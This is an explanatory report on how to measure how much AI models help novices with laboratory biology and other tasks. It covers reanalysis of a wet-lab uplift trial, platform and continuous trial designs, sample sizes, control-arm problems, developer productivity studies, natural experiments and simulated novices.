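*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed bridging evidence for the wet-lab trial. This joint SecureBio and RAND analysis, published on 6 November 2026, uses the trial's records and the participants' conversations with LLMs. Some people had taken the trial as proof that a lack of practical know-how was the main obstacle for novices, while others thought the mid-2025 models were not good enough. The transcripts made it possible to check how often each explanation was right.

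Rodriguez and colleagues focused on the start of the DNA task, when participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. This part required no manual skill, so LLMs should have been especially useful. Everything that followed also depended on getting it right, and success was fairly easy to verify from the participants' laboratory notebooks.

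In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the LLM arm requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the correct ones. Only 12 people completed the task, so it looked as if 44 had known what to do but failed in the laboratory.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used an incorrect combination, including the four the original analysis had counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method.

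| Stage of the DNA task | Original coding | New coding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and a suitable method | Not separately coded | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Under the new coding, 17 of the 65 people who failed never requested materials, 31 made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, and only 17 had a workable plan but failed anyway. Among people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, while the original coding had implied about 21%.

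Practical skill still mattered, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed. But bad plans were a bigger problem than the original coding suggested, and the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. These figures cover only the LLM arm, so they can't show whether people would have planned better without LLMs. Some participants may have received good advice and ignored it.

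Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most. On the DNA task, a 2026 model recommended the right pieces and method, where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The newer models also handled poorly written questions much better, which could matter just as much for novices, who often don't know which details to include.

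This is good evidence that one cause of the null result has weakened. But rerunning old questions can't reproduce the whole conversation, because a participant who got a better answer to their first question would have asked different questions afterwards. Some participants would also have misunderstood correct advice or failed to follow it. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

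### How much better plans might have mattered

A simple calculation shows how large the effect of better advice could be. Suppose that all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan, and that 41% of them had succeeded, as among the 29 who did have one:

60 × 12/29 ≈ 25

About 25 of the 77 people in the LLM arm would then have completed the task, instead of 12. Their success rate would have been 32% instead of 16%, compared with 18% in the control arm, even though nobody had become any better at laboratory work.

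This is an illustration and not a forecast, mainly because the 29 people may have been more skilled than the other 31. Someone who noticed that a model's advice was wrong and found the right plan was probably also more careful in the laboratory. If the other 31, with a workable plan, had succeeded only half as often as the 29, the total would have been about 18.

The 41% is also uncertain because it comes from so few people. Its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%, which by the same calculation gives 15 to 36 successes. But the calculation assumes that better models would help only with planning. If they also helped people correct mistakes in the laboratory, or encouraged some of the 17 who never requested materials to start, the total could be higher than 25.

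The calculation covers only one task, and much of that task's difficulty could be solved at a computer. It is not evidence that the success rate would double for growing cells, where most of the LLM arm already succeeded, or for producing a virus, where people may have failed for other reasons.

The trial's main result would probably have changed less in absolute terms. Of the 12 people who completed the DNA task, four also completed the other two central tasks. If a third of the 25 had done so too, about eight of the 77, or 11%, would have completed all three. This figure is very rough because it is based on only four actual successes, but it is higher than the 7% that the median forecaster expected from a repeat of the trial in 2026. The forecasters made their predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis.

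## Repeating trials on a regular schedule

A bridging test can show that an old null result no longer deserves much trust, but measuring how much a newer model helps people takes another trial. Models are now released too quickly for anyone to run a trial on each one. In February 2026, a METR researcher who had worked on the wet-lab trial proposed a regular schedule instead, with perhaps two trials a year at first and more later, each testing several models. Between trials, developers would keep running benchmarks on every new model.

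The trials would also show how far to trust those benchmarks, since each model tested would have both a benchmark score and a measured uplift. If novices consistently gained more from higher-scoring models, testers could use a new model's score to estimate its uplift before the next trial. If scores rose for a year but novices did no better, a further rise in scores would be weaker evidence of danger.

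Establishing such a link would take a while. Two trials a year with three models each would give six pairs of scores and uplifts a year, and with 80 people per arm, each uplift estimate could easily be off by 10 percentage points. The newest model would also tend to score higher than any model in the trials, so testers would have to extrapolate. On benchmarks where models already score near the maximum, further progress may not show up. Questions from participants' transcripts, such as those Rodriguez and colleagues studied, might be better for testing models between trials.

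How current the evidence would be depends on how often trials start and how long each takes to publish. Suppose every trial starts with newly released models, D months pass between the first session and publication, and a new trial starts every P months. The models in the latest published trial are then D months old at publication and D + P months old just before the next trial is published.

| Months between trial starts (P) | Months from first session to publication (D) | Age of the latest evidence | Average age |
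|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 8 to 20 months | 14 months |
| 6 | 8 | 8 to 14 months | 11 months |
| 6 | 3 | 3 to 9 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 3 | 3 to 6 months | 4.5 months |

The wet-lab trial took almost eight months from first session to publication. Cutting this to three months would leave eight weeks for sessions and about a month to release the main result. For a team already running two trials a year, the shorter timeline would make the evidence five months more recent on average. Doubling to four trials a year would gain only another month and a half. METR thinks teams can shorten these studies without losing rigor, now that they know more about how to run them.

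### Releases that developers cannot reverse

METR's proposal applies only where developers can meaningfully reverse a release. Suppose a company releases a model in March, and a trial in July shows that it gives novices dangerous help. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards immediately. The public will have had four months of access with weaker safeguards, which METR considers tolerable if misuse is unlikely. METR makes an exception when the stakes are too high to wait for the next trial or the wait is too long.

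Even then, the reversal is only partial, because people keep the advice they received before the filters were tightened. Almost nothing can be reversed with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them and can remove the safeguards. Trial results that arrive after the release can therefore be used to warn governments, but not to limit access.

The developer of an open-weight model would therefore need the evidence before publishing the weights. It could wait for the next scheduled trial, but with two trials a year, that might take nine months even if results came out quickly. It could also rely on an earlier trial of closed models with similar abilities. OpenAI's closed models passed gpt-oss-120b's ECI score nearly eight months before its release. A trial as fast as the wet-lab trial would have had just enough time to finish if it had started on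 the day the closed model came out.

This approach would work only if the trial had used the closed models without filters, as Active Site did. The developer would also have to compare the two models on biology benchmarks.

### How a platform trial works

Medical researchers also have to test new treatments while older trials are still running. In a platform trial, treatments enter and leave over time but share one control arm and one protocol. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) calls the design "perpetual" and contrasts it with an ordinary trial with several arms, which researchers run once.

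The British RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for patients hospitalized with COVID-19, is a well-known example. The researchers wrote a protocol that specified who could take part, which outcomes mattered and how they would compare treatments with usual care. The protocol did not depend on any one drug, so they could add a treatment by amending it. A computer randomly assigned each new patient to usual care or to one of the treatments being tested at the time, and the patients on usual care were the control group for several treatments at once.

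An independent committee examined the results as they came in, but the researchers could not see them. In June 2020, about three months after the first patient joined, the team stopped testing hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, because it had shown no benefit. That month the team also announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The team later added other treatments, including a combination of two antibodies.

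In an uplift trial, the treatments would be AI models. The team would open an arm when a developer released a new flagship model, and close it after collecting enough data or when the developer withdrew the model. The tasks, grading and recruitment rules would stay the same.

Checking results before a trial ends, known as an interim analysis, can raise the risk of a false alarm. If researchers check the data five times and accept a 5% risk each time, the overall risk rises to about 14%. The protocol therefore has to set stricter standards for the early checks, so that only a very large effect can end an arm early.

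The reasons for stopping also differ between drugs and AI models. Closing a drug's arm because it shows no benefit does little harm, since doctors will not use the drug. But people may take a finding of no uplift as reassurance about a model that millions of people use. An arm closed early for showing no uplift will have few participants and a wide confidence interval, so it will provide little reassurance. A clear early sign of uplift, however, is a good reason to tell the developer at once.

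Slow outcomes make interim analyses less useful. If each participant's sessions run for eight weeks, an interim analysis has no final results from anyone who joined in the past eight weeks. *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much efficiency platform trials lose to such delays. Researchers could use intermediate steps as an early signal, but the models in the wet-lab trial seemed to help more with starting tasks than with finishing them, so early steps could make a model look more helpful than it was.

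### How many people it takes

Suppose that 6% of novices succeed without a model, roughly as in the wet-lab trial, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a model that raises the rate to 21%. This is an uplift of 15 percentage points, the size METR used as an example of a large effect. With a 5% false-alarm risk, the first factor in the sample-size formula is about 7.85, so the number per arm is

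n = 7.85 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 0.15² ≈ 78

or about 80 people. Active Site's factor of 8.6 gave a 90% chance of detection because its calculation looked for an effect in only one direction, whereas this one would also detect harm.

Testing three models in separate trials takes six arms of 80 people, or 480 people in total. If the models share a control arm, four arms and 320 people are enough. In general, with n people per arm, testing k models takes (k + 1) × n people with a shared control arm and 2k × n without one, so the reduction in participants approaches half as the number of models grows. At the wet-lab trial's average cost per participant, needing 160 fewer people would save about $2 million.

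| Success rate with the model, against 6% without | People per arm | Three models sharing a control arm | Three separate trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 80 | 320 | 480 |
| 16% | 150 | 600 | 900 |
| 12% | 350 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| 9% | 1,200 | 4,800 | 7,200 |

Regularly scheduled wet-lab trials can therefore realistically detect only large effects. A doubling from 6% to 12% would matter greatly to a biosecurity official, but detecting it for three models would take about nine times as many participants as the first wet-lab trial had.

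Sharing a control arm also means that chance variation in that arm affects every comparison. If only one or two of its 80 people succeeded instead of the expected five, all three models would look more helpful than they were. Testing three models also gives three chances of a false alarm. A standard correction for this raises the requirement to just over 100 people per arm, or about 410 in total, which cancels more than half of the reduction in participants gained by sharing the arm. A safety team might reasonably skip the correction and treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further, since missing real uplift is probably worse than a false alarm.

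None of these samples is large enough to compare models. If one model raised the success rate to 15% and its successor raised it to 21%, researchers would need about 640 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller trials could show that both models help, but usually not that the newer one helps more.

### What a continuous trial would add

METR also suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers constantly need evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting new participants and observe how they perform as developers release new models.

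To enroll 320 people across four arms in six months, a team would have to start about 12 people a week. If each person attended sessions for eight weeks, about 100 people would be in the laboratory at any time. That is fewer than the 153 who took part in the wet-lab trial, but the laboratory would have to stay open all year.

A continuous trial might not produce results sooner. If new participants were split equally among four arms, a new model's arm would gain three people a week and take six months to reach 80, and the last of them would finish two months after that. When the developer released its next flagship, after about two months, only about five people would have completed their sessions with the current model. A trial that starts everyone on the same day would have all 80 results after eight weeks, although the wait for that trial to begin could be up to six months.

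A continuous trial seems better suited to tracking what novices can do with the best models available at any given time. Researchers could give half of the new participants access to all current models and the other half only the internet, then follow both groups' success rates from quarter to quarter. They would learn less about any particular model, but they could detect a large rise in uplift without choosing in advance which model to test.

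### Why earlier control data can mislead

A team running repeated trials can save money by reusing the previous trial's control arm, but the comparison may be unfair if something besides the treatment has changed since then. Medical researchers call the reused participants non-concurrent controls, because they joined the trial before the treatment was added. In RECOVERY, dexamethasone became part of usual care after June 2020, so patients who had received usual care in April were no longer a fair comparison for a drug added that autumn.

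The same could happen with novices. Suppose that 6% of the control arm succeeded in 2025, and that 12% of a new control arm would succeed in 2027 because students had learned more biology from AI tutors before joining. If 18% succeed with a new model in 2027, the true uplift is 6 percentage points, but comparing with the 2025 controls would give 12. The error could also go the other way. People used to relying on AI may be worse at working from textbooks, so the old controls would make the new model look less helpful than it is.

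People's growing skill with AI also affects comparisons between models. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that a complete novice might gain little from AI but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

Researchers can separate growing skill from better models by including an arm with the old model in the next trial. Suppose 12% of people succeed with model A in the spring. In the autumn, 16% succeed with model A and 18% with its successor, model B. Of the 6-point rise from 12% to 18%, 4 points came from changes in the participants or their surroundings and 2 from the better model. With 80 people per arm, these figures would be very imprecise.

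Better AI features in search engines could also raise success in both arms while uplift stays the same, an example of what one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem. A scheduled trial could guard against this by keeping one control condition the same every year, with no AI at all. It could also add a second control arm with the tools people ordinarily use, which would require another 80 participants.

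### METR's repeated developer trial

An unchanged control condition works only if participants will accept it. METR (2026) had difficulty getting participants to accept one when it repeated a trial of AI tools for programmers.

In the original trial, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects from February to June 2025. They listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

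METR started the new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original trial had found that AI slowed developers down. The new results suggested a speedup for both returning and new developers, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

| Developers | AI tools | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
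|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new results suggest that AI went from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up. METR thinks AI probably helped more by early 2026, but it considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much more. The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

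If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer holds back those four tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks developers submit.

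METR also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish the tasks that didn't allow AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble recording their time because they did unrelated work while an AI agent was running. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. The missing tasks and people do seem to have lowered the estimates, but errors in recorded time could have raised or lowered them.

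In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the original trial recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the original slowdown may have been somewhat exaggerated too, and the change in results between the trials could partly reflect which tasks developers were willing to submit.

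A control arm can get worse from one trial to the next even if the protocol stays the same. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who do will be less typical. Repeated trials are therefore least reliable when uplift is growing fastest, which is also when officials most need them.

### Could the same happen in a laboratory?

Wet-lab trials have some protection. Researchers choose the tasks, so participants can't withhold the ones where AI would help most. Researchers also control the laptops and the network, and few novices are used to working with AI in a laboratory. But participants go home after each session, where they can ask a chatbot what went wrong. One practitioner expected cheating to be much more common than in drug trials, because people in the control arm can easily get the treatment.

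A modest amount of cheating can make a trial much less sensitive. If a fifth of the control arm got as much help from AI as the LLM arm did, the control arm's success rate in the earlier example would rise from 6% to 9%. The measured uplift would fall from 15 percentage points to 12, and the team would need about 135 people per arm instead of 80. The little cheating that participants admitted to in the wet-lab trial probably had a small effect, but the effect may be larger in a trial where participants expect more from the models.

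The practitioners suggested scheduling the arms at different times so that participants don't share advice, and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. They also recommended paying people in ways that reward compliance, because incentives for success may encourage the control arm to cheat. It is safer to report the result both with and without the people who confess than to simply drop them, since those who cheat may be the most determined.

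METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. In METR's recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had AI and only the model differed.

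### What teams tried in 2026

Nobody seems to have published an uplift study run as a full platform trial, in which each model has its own arm and arms are added and dropped over time. The wet-lab trial combined its models in a single LLM arm, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covered several models but was a single study.

An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), came closer in some respects. It tested a model before its release with 527 people who had little or no training in the relevant science. They planned fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One group planned with the model and another with only the internet. A third group used the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second.

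This design let the researchers use some people's work twice. They counted the third group's first-day plans as control data, so in biology they could compare 49 plans made with the model against 90 made without it. The comparison between the third group's two days is weaker because nobody in the study had a second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

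Gupta and colleagues set their criteria in advance and found that the model met the criterion for material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a retest using the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a useful precedent for reusing a protocol, although the retest evaluated new safeguards rather than a more capable successor.

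Gupta and colleagues expect that researchers will have to recalibrate the scoring and thresholds as models improve. In a repeated trial, a change in scoring could then be mistaken for a change in uplift. Researchers can check for this by having the new graders score a sample of the old plans.

Active Site said in February 2026 that it was committed to repeating its trial, and it has since run or begun a new novice study. MATS's *Active Site*, a page from an AI safety research training program, describes the data the group expects from this 2026 study, including chat logs, surveys and weekly notebook entries. Active Site wants to combine these with data from earlier studies to estimate how participants would have done with a different model. It has not published the new study's results, so outsiders cannot yet tell how comparable the two trials are. Even if they are closely matched, trials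 a year apart would be half as frequent as METR proposed.

### What a schedule requires

Developers would have to guarantee access to model snapshots for longer than a single trial. A team that runs two trials a year and keeps an old model's arm open in the next trial needs that model for about eight months from the first session. Models often stay publicly available that long. GPT-5, for example, will have been available for 16 months when OpenAI withdraws it. But researchers can't plan around a model that its developer may withdraw at any time, and the public version has filters that a study of worst-case ability needs to avoid.

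Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers could provide snapshots of old models through secure research environments, without keeping those models open to the public. The agreement with the developer should also keep the hidden instructions, tools and filters unchanged. A team that wants to repeat the same comparison for many years could add an open-weight model and keep its own copy. That model would fall further behind the frontier each year, but changes in how well people did with it could not come from changes in the model.

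The ethics board would need to approve a protocol that covers both current and future models. The board could set conditions for adding an arm, such as a limit on what the model can do and a security review, and ask to see only the arms that don't meet them. It should still review the protocol regularly, because a task that is safe to give novices with today's models may not be safe with much better ones.

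Participants may be harder to recruit, since every trial needs new ones. For Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants. At that rate, two trials a year with 320 people each would take about 8,500 invitations, and probably more for a study that lasts eight weeks instead of one or two days. A winter trial would also probably attract fewer undergraduates than a summer one, which is another reason for each trial to have its own control arm.

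Running trials on a schedule also requires permanent staff. If results take eight months and a new trial starts every six, the team will be analyzing one trial while running the next, which is hard for the four people who ran the first. METR suggests that AI companies could jointly fund the trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Whoever pays, the researchers should settle their right to publish before the first session. One practitioner said contracts can secure this right, but a team that depends on a single company for both money and models will struggle to insist on it.

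## Shorter studies and substitutes for a full trial

Even with two trials a year, developers will release models that no trial has tested yet. Quicker studies can provide some evidence in the meantime. They save time by leaving out parts of a full trial, such as the control arm without AI, the laboratory, random assignment or the human participants. The more they leave out, the less directly they measure uplift.

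### Comparing two models on one task

A study can measure uplift without a no-AI control arm by naming an older model as the baseline. Researchers randomly assign each participant the old model or the new one and give everyone the same task, so nobody has to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refuse to work without it.

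METR's pilot of this design compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months later. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training, run faster. METR found that people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

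A measure such as a script's running time gives researchers more information per participant than a count of passes and failures. A wet-lab trial would usually need hundreds of people per arm to tell two models apart. Running time can show smaller differences because researchers can record it throughout the session and every participant makes some measurable progress.

The speed-up depends on the level of performance that researchers choose as the target. Suppose people using the old model cut the script's running time by 40% in the first 4.4 hours and by only another two percentage points in the rest of the day. People who reached 42% in 4.4 hours with the new model would count as 1.8 times as fast, even though the two groups' scripts were almost equally good at that point. The whole curve of progress over time is therefore worth reporting along with the ratio.

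The pilot used only one task, which is a bigger limitation. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for that script, but the speed-up on another programming task might be much larger or zero. The pilot also provides little evidence about novices in a laboratory, who have different skills and fail in different ways.

With a task ready in advance, researchers could probably finish a study like this within two weeks of a model's release. But METR published the pilot 174 days after Fable 5's release, by which time Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Developing a new method presumably took some of that time, so a repeat should be faster. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first developer trial, 40 eight-hour sessions would cost $48,000, plus staff and computing.

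### Multiplying speed-ups across generations

A comparison between two models doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. In principle, researchers can work this out by multiplying the results of several studies:

speed-up over no AI = s × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Here s is the speed-up from an early model compared with working without AI, measured in an old trial with a conventional control arm. Each r is the speed-up of one model over the previous one. Researchers would no longer have to ask anyone to work without AI, but the uncertainty would grow with every comparison.

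If the studies are independent and equally precise, the margin of error on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of their number. The table assumes a 1.8-fold speed-up in every comparison, with an illustrative 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.5.

| Comparisons multiplied | Estimated speed-up | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 3.3 to 10.4 |
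| 4 | 10.5 | 5.4 to 20.6 |

After four comparisons, the top of the interval is almost four times the bottom, and the uncertainty in s would widen it further. Larger studies would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. If every study overestimated the speed-up by 10%, the product of four estimates would be 46% too high.

Changes in the tasks could easily cause such an error. A task that takes a day without AI may take a later model two minutes, so researchers have to introduce harder tasks as models improve. People also start doing things they wouldn't have attempted before. A developer might use AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Calling this a 20-fold gain exaggerates the benefit if the developer would otherwise have done without the chart. Timing only the kind of work people did before AI understates the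 gain, because it leaves out the value of the new things they can do.

Records of people's current work are therefore better for setting an upper limit on the gain, and analyzing them requires no new participants. According to its *Notes* page, METR has tried this with 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The result of METR's pilot can't simply be multiplied by the result of its first developer trial, in which AI made tasks take 19% longer. The developers in that trial used tools from early 2025, and the comparisons needed to link those tools to Opus 4.6 are missing. They also worked on their own projects, so their tasks differed from the pilot's.

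Success rates are even harder to multiply than speeds because they can't exceed 100%. Starting from the wet-lab control arm's 6.6%, four 1.8-fold increases would give 69%, and a fifth would give 125%. Researchers can avoid this by multiplying odds instead, but that doesn't correct for changes in tasks or participants.

### Computer tasks instead of laboratory work

Replacing laboratory work with computer tasks removes the need for cell cultures, equipment and 39 half-day sessions, but it also leaves out many of the steps where novices fail. The study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, shows how much leaving out these steps can matter.

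*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with LLMs also did better than experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Some tasks took up to 13 hours, so participants had time to ask follow-up questions and compare answers from several models.

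The wet-lab trial's Bayesian estimate for a typical laboratory task was a ratio of only 1.42, with an upper limit of 2.62. The models were similar, since participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The difference must therefore come mostly from the tasks, the participants and how the researchers ran the studies.

One likely reason is that people in a long laboratory trial have other ways to fill gaps in their knowledge. In a hypothetical example, 10% of novices can answer a difficult question in an afternoon using the internet, and 42% can with an LLM, a ratio of 4.2. Over eight weeks, with textbooks, videos and many attempts, perhaps 50% would find a workable plan without an LLM and 60% with one. If 40% of the people with a workable plan in each group then succeeded in the laboratory, the final success rates would be 20% and 24%, a ratio of 1.2.

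The participants differed too. Some people in the computer-based study had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have benefited more from the models than typical novices would. The ten people who did the written and multiple-choice tasks alternated between working with and without LLMs. This design controls for differences in ability and requires fewer people, but ten is a small sample of novices, and the order was fixed instead of random.

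On one virology task, novices in both groups received the published paper the task was based on. The researchers think this probably reduced the measured uplift, because nobody had to find the most important source. Different materials could have changed the result considerably, even with the same models.

A computer-based task is a reasonable test of whether a model can give novices the knowledge or plans they need. If novices can't produce a workable plan with a model's help, they will probably struggle in a laboratory too. A model might still help them there, though, by examining photographs of a failed experiment. If they do produce a good plan, the task hasn't tested whether they can carry it out in a laboratory.

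Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. The model's own score is therefore probably the better worst-case estimate on questions like these, since a novice who copied its answers would do about as well. The novices' scores are more useful for judging how far ordinary users fall short of the model.

The written tasks took two months, but the study was no quicker to publish than the wet-lab trial. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection, and the paper came out nine months later. The wet-lab paper came out about six months after GPT-5. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so most of the evidence concerned even older models.

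### A small study for every release

One informal proposal is to pay people to complete about 50 tasks with each new model. If each task takes an hour and an engineer costs $200 an hour, a round costs $10,000. The tasks should be economically important, fairly difficult and easy to grade. Each round needs people who have not seen the tasks before.

Ten people could do the work in a day, so the results could be ready within a week of a release, or before the release if the developer gave researchers early access. Having two or three people try each task would give more reliable times but raise the cost to $20,000 or $30,000. Experts in a valuable field might cost ten times as much as ordinary engineers.

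Fifty tasks are enough to measure large changes in speed. If two thirds of people finish a given task within a factor of 1.8 of the typical time, then with one attempt per task for each model, the 95% interval would extend from about 20% below the estimated speed-up to 27% above it. That is precise enough to detect a 1.8-fold speed-up but not a 10% one.

Success rates are less informative at this size. With 50 independent attempts per model, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to about 45%. They would usually miss an increase from 20% to 30%, which could still matter for a dangerous task. Precision would be somewhat worse in practice, because the same few people would each do several tasks and their attempts would not be fully independent.

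Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on tasks that are valuable and easy to grade. A set of such tasks will therefore tend to overstate progress on other tasks, and developers could also improve their scores by training on similar ones. Keeping the tasks secret and replacing some each round would help, although each replacement would make the rounds harder to compare.

A study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how ambiguous small studies can be. Across four workplace tasks, people with AI scored 25% more points on average than people without it, and 61% more points per minute. The difference in time was not statistically significant, but these scores are consistent with the AI group taking roughly 22% less time, so the study may have been too small to confirm a real saving.

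Small studies can also take place in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of one. A short task, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, might fit between two model releases, but growing cells or producing a virus would still take weeks.

### Natural experiments and staggered launches

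When an outside event changes who can use a model, researchers can compare people's work before and after. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in those three days. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark.

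The analysis used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When programmers want to change a project, they open a pull request, and if someone accepts the change it is merged into the project. Hua measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days and compared the Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5:

effect = change among Fable 5 users when they had access − change among other developers on the same dates

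Subtracting the other developers' change accounts for anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday. A steady trend in the users' work is also less likely to explain a difference, because they lost the model and then regained it.

| Comparison | Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5, against the suspension | Merge rate | +1.4 percentage points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
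| Five upgrades to newer Claude models | Merge rate | −0.9 percentage points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Upgrades, against developers who did not switch | Merged pull requests per week | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work, but the merge rate is a poor way to detect improvement. People who later used Fable 5 already had 93% of their pull requests merged before its release, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only about seven percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so most merges show only that this person was satisfied with the work.

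Programmers may also give a better model harder work, in which case the merge rate could stay the same while they accomplish much more. The treatment was weak too, since Fable 5 users named the model in only 27% of their pull requests in the two weeks after access returned.

METR's pilot found that people completed a fixed task nearly twice as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, though it didn't test the newer Opus 4.8 as the comparison. Both findings could easily be right, because a programmer might finish the same script in half the time without having a larger share of changes accepted, then spend the saved time on something that never appears on GitHub.

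Natural experiments can be very fast because the records already exist. Hua's observation period ended on 15 July, and each pull request could be classified as merged or not after seven days, so an analyst with the code ready could have had the main result by about 22 July. Hua collected most of the data on 2 November, perhaps partly to cover the September upgrades. Hua published the paper that month, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

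Instead of waiting for a natural experiment, a developer could release a model to a random half of its users first, then compare the two halves before giving everyone access. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed both natural experiments and phased launches like this. Random assignment would make the comparison fairer than Hua's, and companies have enough users to detect small effects. For example, detecting a rise in a success rate from 93% to 94% would take about 9,500 users in each group.

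A company can't study dangerous abilities by releasing a model to half the public and counting how many people make a virus. Successful misuse would also be rare and hidden. The company could instead measure harmless work that requires some of the same skills, for example by giving half the groups in a university laboratory course the new model a few weeks before the others. Students would be easier to recruit for this than for a trial that denied some of them the model completely, but their results would depend on the course and would be weak evidence of how much the model helps someone working without a teacher.

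### AI systems that play the novice

Researchers can replace paid participants with an AI system told to behave like a novice. The simulated novice asks the tested model for help, interprets the answers and writes a plan. A control group of simulated novices uses only a search engine, and graders compare the two groups' plans. Researchers could run hundreds of these exchanges on the night of a model's release.

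A system told that it knows no virology still has what it learned in training. It may use the right technical terms, mention the one detail that matters or detect an error that a real beginner would miss. If this raised the plans' scores in both groups, measured uplift could fall, because the simulated control group would already have the knowledge that a real person would need a model's help to learn.

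In the computer-based study, novices often failed to get the models' full knowledge into their final answers. A simulated novice that used good advice efficiently would lose less of that knowledge than real novices did. A realistic simulation would also have to reproduce habits that researchers might not expect, such as never uploading an image, which was true of 40% of the LLM arm in the wet-lab trial.

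Running more simulations would not correct these errors. A thousand runs can estimate the simulated novices' success rate to within about three percentage points, but such a narrow interval could give false confidence in a forecast about real people.

Researchers could test this method against the wet-lab trial by giving simulated novices the trial's tasks and the models its participants used, then checking whether they ask similar questions, get stuck at the same points and request the same wrong materials as the real participants did. They could adjust the simulation using some of the tasks and test it on the others, as long as the AI system playing the novice had not seen the trial's results in training.

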